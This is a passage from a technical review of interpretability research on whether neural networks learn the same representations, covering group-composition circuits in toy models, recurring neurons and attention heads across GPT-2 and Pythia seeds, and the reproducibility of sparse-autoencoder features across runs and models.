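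They found that the matrices of a representation permute a small set of vectors. For one common representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A complete circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, or 25 neurons in total. This explains the cosets, because all the permutations in a coset move a given vector to the same place.

The number of neurons a representation needs also helps to explain how often networks learn it. Another four-dimensional representation of S5 has at least ten such vectors and therefore needs 100 neurons. Networks learned it less often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues.

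To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, without trying every input. An incomplete explanation should give a weak guarantee or none. For 45 of 100 networks, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing, and many of these networks visibly didn't fit the explanation. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network. That doesn't refute it, because turning an explanation into a proof involves choices that may make the guarantee too pessimistic.

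Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account can't apply. The effects went in the same direction, so the interventions were weaker evidence than they had seemed. Even though researchers could examine every weight and every possible input, the best explanation covered only about half of the networks.

A later proof clarifies why different seeds lead to different representations. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised form of training for a two-layer network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying a ReLU. They proved that, for any finite group, each neuron almost certainly ends up with a single irreducible representation and its mirror image. If the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter, as in modular addition,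 each neuron ends up with the representation that was strongest in its random starting weights, and all except the trivial one are equally likely. A very wide network of this kind would therefore contain neurons for nearly every representation, whatever its seed. In practice, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, researchers still find out which representations a network uses only after training it.

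### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (May 2025) that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both.

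This requires a modulus that splits into suitable factors, but networks also learn to add with prime moduli, which have no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced *approximate cosets*. A typical neuron's response rises and falls like a wave as one input increases. If the modulus is 66 and the wave has 11 peaks, the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form an exact coset. With a modulus of 67, its responses to these numbers are only nearly equal. An approximate coset is a set of numbers that fall at nearly the same point in the wave's cycle, even if the numbers themselves are far apart.

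Each frequency picks out a set of plausible answers, and the correct one stands out when the network combines several frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for a modulus of 59, five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer leads every other by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of 590, seven are enough.

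They tested the account on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves without reducing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed an extra kind of wave.

Architecture had a large effect on how many frequencies a network learned. With a modulus of 59, an MLP with one hidden layer and fixed input vectors learned all 29 possible frequencies. Adding a layer, or letting the network learn its input vectors, cut this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for all groups, but they didn't test groups between modular addition and full sets of rearrangements.

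### The Pizza as the shadow of a doughnut

An overlapping team challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza more directly in December 2025. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, consider a network that keeps the positions of both inputs:

(cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b).

As a and b each go round a circle, these four numbers trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the first number to the third and the second to the fourth gives

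(cos a + cos b, sin a + sin b),

which is twice the Pizza's average. The Pizza's disc is therefore a linear projection of the torus, much as a shadow is a flat projection of a solid object. In a true Clock, by contrast, the neurons would receive a point on the circle for a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that this can't happen if each neuron's input is the sum of one wave in a and another in b, with both inputs treated alike.

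They trained 703 networks of each of four designs: one with constant attention, one with learned attention, an MLP that adds the two input vectors, and an MLP that keeps them separate. The first three mostly formed discs, and the last formed a torus. They also examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. In a group of neurons with the same frequency, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation, and the points formed a Pizza-like disc. They conclude that the pure Clock doesn't occur naturally.

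Constant and learned attention still differ in some ways. With learned attention, some neurons in the first MLP layer also contain a wave in a + b, which requires the kind of multiplication that defines the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention here as a weak nonlinearity.

How much the two attention designs differ depends on the measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared them using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. For the inputs that activate neurons most strongly, the distance was 0.03, compared with 0.29 between the two MLP designs. For Zhong and colleagues' measure of how symmetrically a network treats its inputs, the distances were 0.78 and 1.35. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the attention designs as very close under all metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the distance of 0.78.

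### What is left of the disagreement

The later studies give good reason to doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are cleanly separate algorithms. Whether the networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the definition includes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all four designs map a torus, which represents the pair of input positions, to a circle, which represents the position of the sum. But any network that starts with numbers on circles and ends with the right position on a circle has to do this, so agreement at that level follows almost entirely from the task.

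The more specific claims do exclude some possibilities. A network that had memorised the addition table would not need waves, a few frequencies or approximate cosets. Knowing to look for these saves researchers a lot of work, even if the frequencies vary between networks.

The lower-level differences also matter for predicting a network's errors, because a disc loses information about nearly opposite numbers while a torus doesn't. *Math for AI safety* makes the related point that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if they have learned different algorithms.

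In longer calculations, networks with different architectures can carry out different steps even if they use the same representations. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied networks that combine a sequence of group elements. They proved that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time. But a two-layer network has to combine all the elements at once, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A recurrent network reads one element at a time and can keep a running result. A deeper network can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of results, so it needs only three rounds for eight elements.

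### How far the toy results carry

These experiments are useful for refuting general claims. If networks trained on the same simple task with different seeds use different representations, strong universality can't hold for all neural networks. The experiments are less useful for estimating how much two language models have in common, partly because of the task. With a prime modulus, relabelling the numbers turns any frequency into any other, so no frequency suits the task better than another. In S5, where some representations need fewer neurons, networks trained with different seeds learn the same ones more often. Features of language may differ much more in usefulness, which could lead language models to share more features than these small networks do.

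The methods are also harder to apply to larger models. Stander and colleagues point out that they found the work difficult even though they had every possible input, a small network and well-developed mathematics for the task. Two teams with these advantages also explained the same kind of network differently. Researchers studying a language model have none of these advantages.

There is some evidence that similar mechanisms occur outside toy networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model. A circuit of 28 neurons in one MLP layer handles both arithmetic and questions about hours, weekdays and months, such as which month comes six months after August. The month question amounts to 8 + 6 modulo 12, but the circuit does the addition in decimal, so the small networks are only a partial guide to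 the larger one.

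## Retraining the same architecture: which neurons and attention heads return

Small networks trained on group tasks often learn different representations when only the random seed changes. Training on language might make models more likely to learn the same features. Researchers can test this by training the same language model with several seeds and checking which neurons and attention heads reappear. A neuron or head that doesn't reappear even when only the seed differs is unlikely to appear in a model with a different architecture.

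### Matching neurons across five runs

Gurnee and colleagues made the first large measurement of this kind in language models. They ran the same 100 million tokens of varied text through five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in the first model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

A high correlation could arise without a real counterpart. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so the best of so many candidates may correlate fairly well by luck. Two copies could also hold the same information in a layer but divide it among their neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, which approximately rotates the layer's axes. The mixed layer holds the same information and offers the same number of candidates, but the candidates are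 no longer neurons. Each neuron's score is

excess correlation = best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture,

averaged over the four other copies.

Suppose a neuron for French text is matched perfectly by one neuron in the second copy's layer of 4,096, and the neurons in that layer vary equally and independently. A typical random mixture of them then correlates with the French neuron at only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so the excess is close to 1. If the second copy instead spreads the same information evenly over the layer, mixtures correlate with the French neuron about as strongly as single neurons do, and the excess is close to 0. A low excess therefore means that no single neuron in the second copy matches the French neuron, though the layer may still carry the same information.

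| Model | Neurons with an excess above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.26% |

Gurnee and colleagues call the neurons above this threshold universal, but acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on five copies of GPT-2 small, found that the share of universal neurons fell from 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 to 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

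Neurons that match in one retrained copy of a model tend to match in all of them. In GPT-2 medium, a universal neuron's best correlation with any neuron in another copy was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one. The matching neurons also tended to be at a similar depth. Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons usually persist during training, with over 80% of those at one checkpoint still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle ones.

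### What the recurring neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them. Each test measures how much of a neuron's variation disappears once one knows a simple fact about the token, such as whether it contains a digit. They found several families:

- Unigram neurons fire on one word or part of a word. They are the most common type and occur mostly in the first two layers. Some fire on a single letter and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. There were universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.
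- Previous-token neurons depend on the token before the current one, for example on whether it contains a comma.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to a topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada.

Researchers can also describe a neuron by how it changes the scores of possible next tokens. One universal neuron lowers the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Others raise the scores of a related set of tokens, or raise scores for one half of the vocabulary and lower them for the other. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a set of tokens become more common after the middle of the network, but neurons that suppress a set outnumber them in the last layers. Five Pythia models with up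 to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. This arrangement across layers recurs far more reliably than individual neurons do, as weak universality would predict.

Universal neurons usually have large weights and a strongly negative bias, so they seldom fire, but occasionally they fire very strongly. We would expect this of a neuron with one fairly rare meaning. In other neurons, the weighted sums of inputs mostly follow a normal distribution, as expected if many unrelated properties each contributed a little. Looking for neurons that recur across seeds is therefore a useful way to find interpretable ones without choosing concepts in advance.

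Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, so the share of universal neurons is not a count of shared features. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that some duplicates respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones, or that the model combines several imperfect detectors to reduce errors.

It is also uncertain how much these neurons contribute to the model's predictions. Nandan and colleagues report that setting them to zero changed GPT-2 small's predictions considerably, especially in the first layer, while setting all the other neurons to zero had very little effect. Taken literally, this means the model hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. A fairer test would compare groups of neurons of equal size with equally large weights.

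### The same features in different mixtures

The low share of matching neurons looks like strong evidence against universality, but superposition could produce it even if every copy learned the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out the effect for features that are uncorrelated and vary equally. If a neuron in one copy represents feature A alone, and its closest counterpart mixes A, B and C in equal parts, their correlation is

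1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

If one copy pairs A with B and the other pairs B with C, the two neurons share one of their two features and correlate at 0.5. After subtracting the baseline, the second pair would fail a threshold of 0.5 and the first could easily fail too, even though both copies contain all three features.

Longon and colleagues confirmed this in toy models. Pairs of networks with different seeds learned to store up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even for the features that both networks stored, almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the learned directions instead of the neurons. Similarity rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two small networks had stored different features.

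Image classifiers gave a less consistent result. In retrained vision transformers, sparse autoencoders increased the similarity at both layers tested. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, they increased it at a late layer but reduced it at an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer has little superposition to undo, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh any benefit. They acknowledge that they can't check how real networks mix their features, and that an autoencoder might create similarities that don't exist in the networks themselves. Autoencoders trained with different seeds don't always learn the same directions.

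*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) argues that the standard measures for comparing whole layers have the same difficulty, because networks with identical features can look different if they mix those features differently. So the GPT-2 results show that most neurons don't recur, but they provide little evidence about how many features do. Superposition is a plausible explanation for why most neurons don't recur, but some of those neurons may represent different features.

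### Whether larger models share fewer neurons

GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, so Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether the share falls with size. Size can't be the only factor, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small but has a share like GPT-2 medium's. They left the question open because training large models several times is expensive.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared existing models instead of training new ones. The models came from four families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With ten times as many neurons, a pair of models would have three to five times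 as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match would fall by half or more. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend.

To explain the trend, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network has more features than neurons and that the importance of the feature ranked r is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. In their model, the network's capacity to give features their own clean neurons is limited and grows in proportion to the number of neurons N. Making a mixed feature cleaner helps more than purifying one that is already clean. The best allocation then gives clean neurons to the most important features, down to a rank proportional to N^(1/β). Those neurons match across models, while the rest contain mixtures that differ between models. The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The theory explains why the share of matching neurons falls,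 but predicting how fast it falls would require a separate measurement of β.

The matching neurons also became more selective in larger models and responded more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics. One neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters identified JavaScript functions in a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, while a JavaScript neuron without a counterpart scored 0.09. Dravid and colleagues chose these neurons as examples, so the difference may not be typical.

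These results suggest that the answer to Gurnee and colleagues' question is a qualified yes. The models differ in training text and design as well as seed, and the closest counterpart may not be very similar, so the counts aren't comparable with the GPT-2 percentages.

### Matching attention heads

Attention heads are easier to compare than neurons in one respect. A head's attention pattern is a table of how much each token reads from itself and each earlier token, and these tables have the same rows and columns in every copy. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used these tables to compare 26 configurations of small language models. Most had 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer, and half of these had no MLP layers. They trained each configuration from 50 seeds, except for two versions of GPT-2 small with 5 seeds each, for a total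 of 1,210 models.

They measured a head's stability as follows:

1. Run two copies on the same prompt and record the attention pattern of every head.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the chosen head's pattern and that of each head in the same layer of the other copy. Average the results over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the best match, and average these best matches over all the other copies.

Heads in the first and last layers were usually more stable than those in between. In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the dip isn't mainly due to heads moving to a neighbouring layer. Some heads do move, though. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability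 Research* (2025) found that heads that read from the previous token form at similar times in different copies of Pythia-14M, but not in the same places.

These scores lack a null baseline like the random rotation for neurons, and the chance level may be high. Consider one head that always reads from the first token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. On a prompt of n tokens, the cosine similarity of their patterns is

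√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n).

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall could come from the measure itself. For two heads, it gives 0.68 at 5 tokens, 0.42 at 20 and 0.30 at 50, although the heads behave quite differently.

The missing baseline also makes the dip in the middle layers harder to interpret. Bali and colleagues found that heads within an early or late layer resemble one another, while those in the middle are more distinctive. A head in the first layer can therefore be a good match for almost any head in that layer of another copy, but a distinctive head has a good match only if the other copy contains a specific counterpart. This difference may explain some of the dip. Subtracting the similarity between unrelated heads would show how much of the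 dip remains.

### Unstable heads and the residual stream

The failure of unstable heads to return matters less if those heads do little for the model. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They conclude that the deeper the layer, the more important its unstable heads are relative to its other heads. But they describe the correlations between instability and importance as small and somewhat noisy, and each one covers only the heads in one layer of a single copy, often just eight. This is weak evidence that the most important heads are the hardest to find again.

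The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. This could be because different copies divide the same work among their heads in different ways, while the stream contains the sum of the heads' outputs. Bali and colleagues compared heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, but compared streams by centred kernel alignment, which measures whether pairs of inputs that are represented similarly in one network are also represented similarly in the other, and ignores rotations. Because the measures differ, the stream's higher score doesn't show how much more stable it is.

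### The effect of weight decay

Training choices could also affect which heads return. Bali and colleagues trained every configuration with two optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights. One was Adam without weight decay. The other was AdamW, which also shrinks the weights at each step, by 0.001% at the settings they used.

AdamW clearly increased stability in models with 8 or 12 layers and in all the models without MLP layers. The gain was small in 2- and 4-layer models with MLP layers. Predictions were about equally good with either optimiser, so AdamW looks like a way to make findings about heads more reproducible with little or no loss in prediction quality. The evidence is cleaner for the 8-layer models than for GPT-2 small, whose learning rate was twice as high with AdamW as with Adam.

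Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights, which help determine which positions a head attends to, tended to be less stable. The strength of this relation varied greatly, with correlations from −0.84 to −0.03 in the 8-layer models. The perfect correlations they list for 2-layer models are uninformative, because each model gives only two points and a straight line always fits two points.

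Smaller query weights could also raise the similarity scores without making the heads' functions more alike. They tend to reduce the differences between attention scores, so the softmax produces flatter patterns, which resemble one another more. A null baseline for each optimiser would help separate this effect from a real gain in universality.

### Why similar patterns can hide different functions

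An attention pattern shows where a head reads but not what it copies. Two heads could both read from the previous token while one passes on its spelling and the other its part of speech. Their patterns would match perfectly, but a circuit that depended on one couldn't use the other instead.

Many heads also do very little much of the time. Gurnee and colleagues found that heads in GPT-2 medium can effectively switch off by attending only to the marker at the start of the text. For the median head, the vector copied from this marker is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens. They also found individual neurons that push a head towards or away from this state. Two heads that are both switched off have the same attention pattern, even if they do different things when active.

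This behaviour is common in newer models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most heads in Google's Gemma-3-4B read mainly from the starting marker or follow a diagonal pattern, largely regardless of the input. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes similar patterns across many heads and layers. High stability in an early or late layer could therefore come partly from such generic patterns. To show that two heads have the same function, researchers would also need to compare what the heads write to the residual stream, or replace one with the other and check whether the model still works.

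### How far the predictions agree

Copies with different seeds may also disagree about what comes next in a text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the predictions of five copies at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They found four phases:

| Training steps | What happens |
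|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All copies give every token nearly the same probability, so they agree. |
| 16 to 256 | The copies learn how common each token is and become more alike. |
| 256 to 2,000 | They begin to use context and quickly grow apart. |
| After 2,000 | Larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest hardly do. |

The copies' predictions improved throughout, even while they became less similar. Suppose two of four possible tokens are each correct half the time. Two untrained copies give all four tokens a probability of 0.25, so they agree exactly and have a loss of 1.39. Later, one copy gives the two correct tokens 0.6 and 0.2, the other gives them 0.2 and 0.6, and both give the remaining tokens 0.1 each. Both losses have fallen to 1.06, but the KL divergence between the copies has risen from 0 to 0.44.

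By the end of training, the copies agreed more on frequent tokens and on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they agreed less than before training. Function words are also frequent, but analysing frequency and word type together supported the same conclusions. One likely reason is that grammar and many examples narrow down the choice of a function word, while the copies can generalise more differently when predicting a rare noun. The study covers only English and fairly small models, and its main measurements use fewer than 5,000 tokens.

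An average similarity score can hide large differences between kinds of text. Two copies may agree closely on grammar but much less on the rare names and technical terms that a researcher wants to study.

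## Learned feature dictionaries compared across runs and models

Most neurons in a language model have no counterpart in a retrained copy, but the copies may still share features that they spread across their neurons differently. To find out, researchers must first extract the features, usually with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and then compare them. But an SAE is itself a trained network, and training it with a different random seed can produce a different set of features.

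### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE turns an activation vector h from the model into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of z is how strongly that feature is present. In the original design, σ is a ReLU and training minimises

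‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the rest penalizes heavy use of the dictionary. Training usually keeps every column of W_dec at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because it allows only k active features per token.

Researchers make three kinds of comparison with SAEs, and each answers a different question:

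- **Two SAEs on one model.** The model is the same both times, so any disagreement comes from the SAEs.
- **Separate SAEs on two models.** A missing match could come from the models or from the SAEs.
- **One dictionary for several models.** Training itself lines up the features, so the fact that they line up is weak evidence that the models agree.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

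In the language model Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored highly on an automated test. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the first feature.

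Chance matches are not a serious concern here. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two dictionaries and found no matches above 0.7. They also found that matched features behave alike. Their activations typically had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for each feature's second-best match.

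How many features recur depends heavily on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those that used more features per token, and more overlap after longer training. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three values of k, the number of features active per token. The share of features that recurred in all three SAEs was 64% when k was 64, 56% when k was 128, and 3% when k was 256. When k was 256, most features hardly ever fired. The model's vectors have only 512 dimensions, so allowing 256 active features probably restricts the solution very little. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because Lim and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used much smaller dictionaries.

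The type of SAE matters as well. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, along with SAEs of several other types. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
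|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose also found. But they reconstruct the activations less accurately than a TopK SAE, which explains more of the variance with about half as many active features. A more reproducible dictionary is therefore not always a better description of the model. More training doesn't eliminate the unstable features either, as their share in the main TopK setting levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

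### What the unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by deleting features from the SAE's reconstruction. Stable features fire more often, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%, so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Although the deleted unstable features therefore fired more often in total, removing them did much less damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

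The groups also differ in content. Automated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. So the features that an SAE finds only once are mostly about spelling and punctuation and seldom matter much individually, though the Supreme Court example shows that some have a clear meaning.

Researchers may not need many runs to tell which features will recur. Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in the same dictionary recurred more often. They had expected directions far from all others to be the most reliable, because every SAE would have to find them. Closeness to neighbours alone ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, and a combination of six measurements did so 87% of the time. One possible reason is that crowded regions contain important concepts,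 which every run represents with many features.

### How a subspace can recur when its axes do not

An unstable feature may be missing from another SAE because that SAE divides the same region differently.

Imagine a flat sheet of paper inside the much larger activation space, with a clock face drawn on it. Suppose the model uses every direction on the sheet. One SAE learns three features, which point towards 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Feature strengths can't be negative, so three is the smallest number of directions that can reach every point on the sheet. Another SAE learns features that point towards 2, 6 and 10 o'clock, which can also reach every point. For example, adding equal amounts of 10 o'clock and 2 o'clock gives an arrow towards 12.

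Each direction in one SAE is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. At a matching threshold of 0.7, the SAEs share no features on this sheet, although the sheet is the same in both. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in small groups of neurons in 2015.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

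In GPT-2, the main axes of the region spanned by one run's unstable features also described another run's unstable features well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. However, the region is large. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the full space, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The results make it likely that many unstable features are different divisions of a shared region, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not explain all of them.

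To reduce the instability, they also pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to recur, and briefly trained a new SAE initialized with them. This SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations almost as well.

### Separate dictionaries for two models

Matching features between two models is harder, because their activation spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. A cosine similarity between directions in two such spaces has no meaning. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore matched features by when they fire:

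1. Run the same text through both models and pair each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlates with it most strongly.
2. Discard pairs that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens.
3. Discard pairs in which several features share one partner.
4. Compare how the remaining features are arranged in the two spaces.

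For the last step, they used measures designed to compare whole representations. One, SVCCA, finds linear combinations of one model's directions that correlate with linear combinations of the other's. A score of 1 means perfect correspondence. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs and recalculated the score.

The score was 0.70 between the middle layers of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, still far above its baseline of 0.0004. Middle layers generally matched best, while the first layer never differed significantly from chance.

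Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features related to one topic. The table gives SVCCA scores, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets.

| Topic | Features, Pythia | Pythia-70M and 160M | Features, Gemma | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
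| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

All groups scored significantly above chance except countries in the Gemma models. The shuffled scores are higher for small groups because a linear fit has more freedom with fewer points. The gap between 0.83 for emotions and 0.59 for time is therefore less impressive than it looks.

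These results are good evidence that the matched features have a similar arrangement in both models. They are much weaker evidence about how many features match, because typically only about 20% of pairs passed the filters. The filters also bias the results toward agreement, since they keep only pairs that respond to some of the same words. The comparisons used at most 30,000 tokens of text, so a feature that fires on one token in a thousand would fire only about 30 times. With so few examples, matching by correlation can easily pair a feature with the wrong one.

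The models were also closely related, partly because the method needs models that divide text into the same tokens. Other researchers have used SAE features to compare a transformer with Mamba, which has a different architecture. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, a 2026 paper, reports that comparing SAE features instead of raw activations usually makes two models look more alike, especially if the models handle different kinds of data, such as images and text.

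### One dictionary for several models

Training a single dictionary on several models avoids the matching step. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three image models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same 6,144 features. At each training step, the program picks one model at random, encodes its activations as z, and tries to reconstruct the activations of all three:

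loss = the sum, over models j, of ‖h(j) − W_dec(j) z‖.

Training favours shared features because they can reduce all three errors, while a feature that helps to reconstruct only one model reduces just one.

More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models, including features for colours, thin wiry objects, dog faces and the faces of animals in a group. But when a feature fired in one model, it fired on the same part of the image in both of the others only 27% to 34% of the time on average. For the most important hundred or so features, the figure was 50% to 80%.

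Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal. They measured importance partly by a feature's average activation, and universality by how many times it fired in all three models. A feature that fires often tends to score higher on both measures, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion.

They also found that only 23% to 38% of the universal features had a match in an SAE trained on one model alone, and suggested that joint training captures concepts that separate training misses. But even two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model often have many features that don't match. Without their match rate as a baseline, one can't tell how much of the difference comes from joint training.

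A few features fired almost only in DinoV2. They responded to tilted views, the top faces of boxes and lines that converge in the distance. This fits DinoV2's training, which rewards the model for representing different crops of an image consistently.

Comparing language models takes an extra step because they may divide the same text into different tokens. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) aligned the tokens of four language models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Their shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate SAEs did.

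During half of the training, all four models jointly determined which features were active. Features fire together by construction in this mode, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the models share features. Ognev and colleagues therefore also tested the models with each one determining its active features alone, and the correlations between models were still 1.8 times as high as those between separately trained SAEs with matched features. Training also rewarded each model's features for reconstructing the other models, so the result shows that a common description is possible but not that each model would arrive at it independently.

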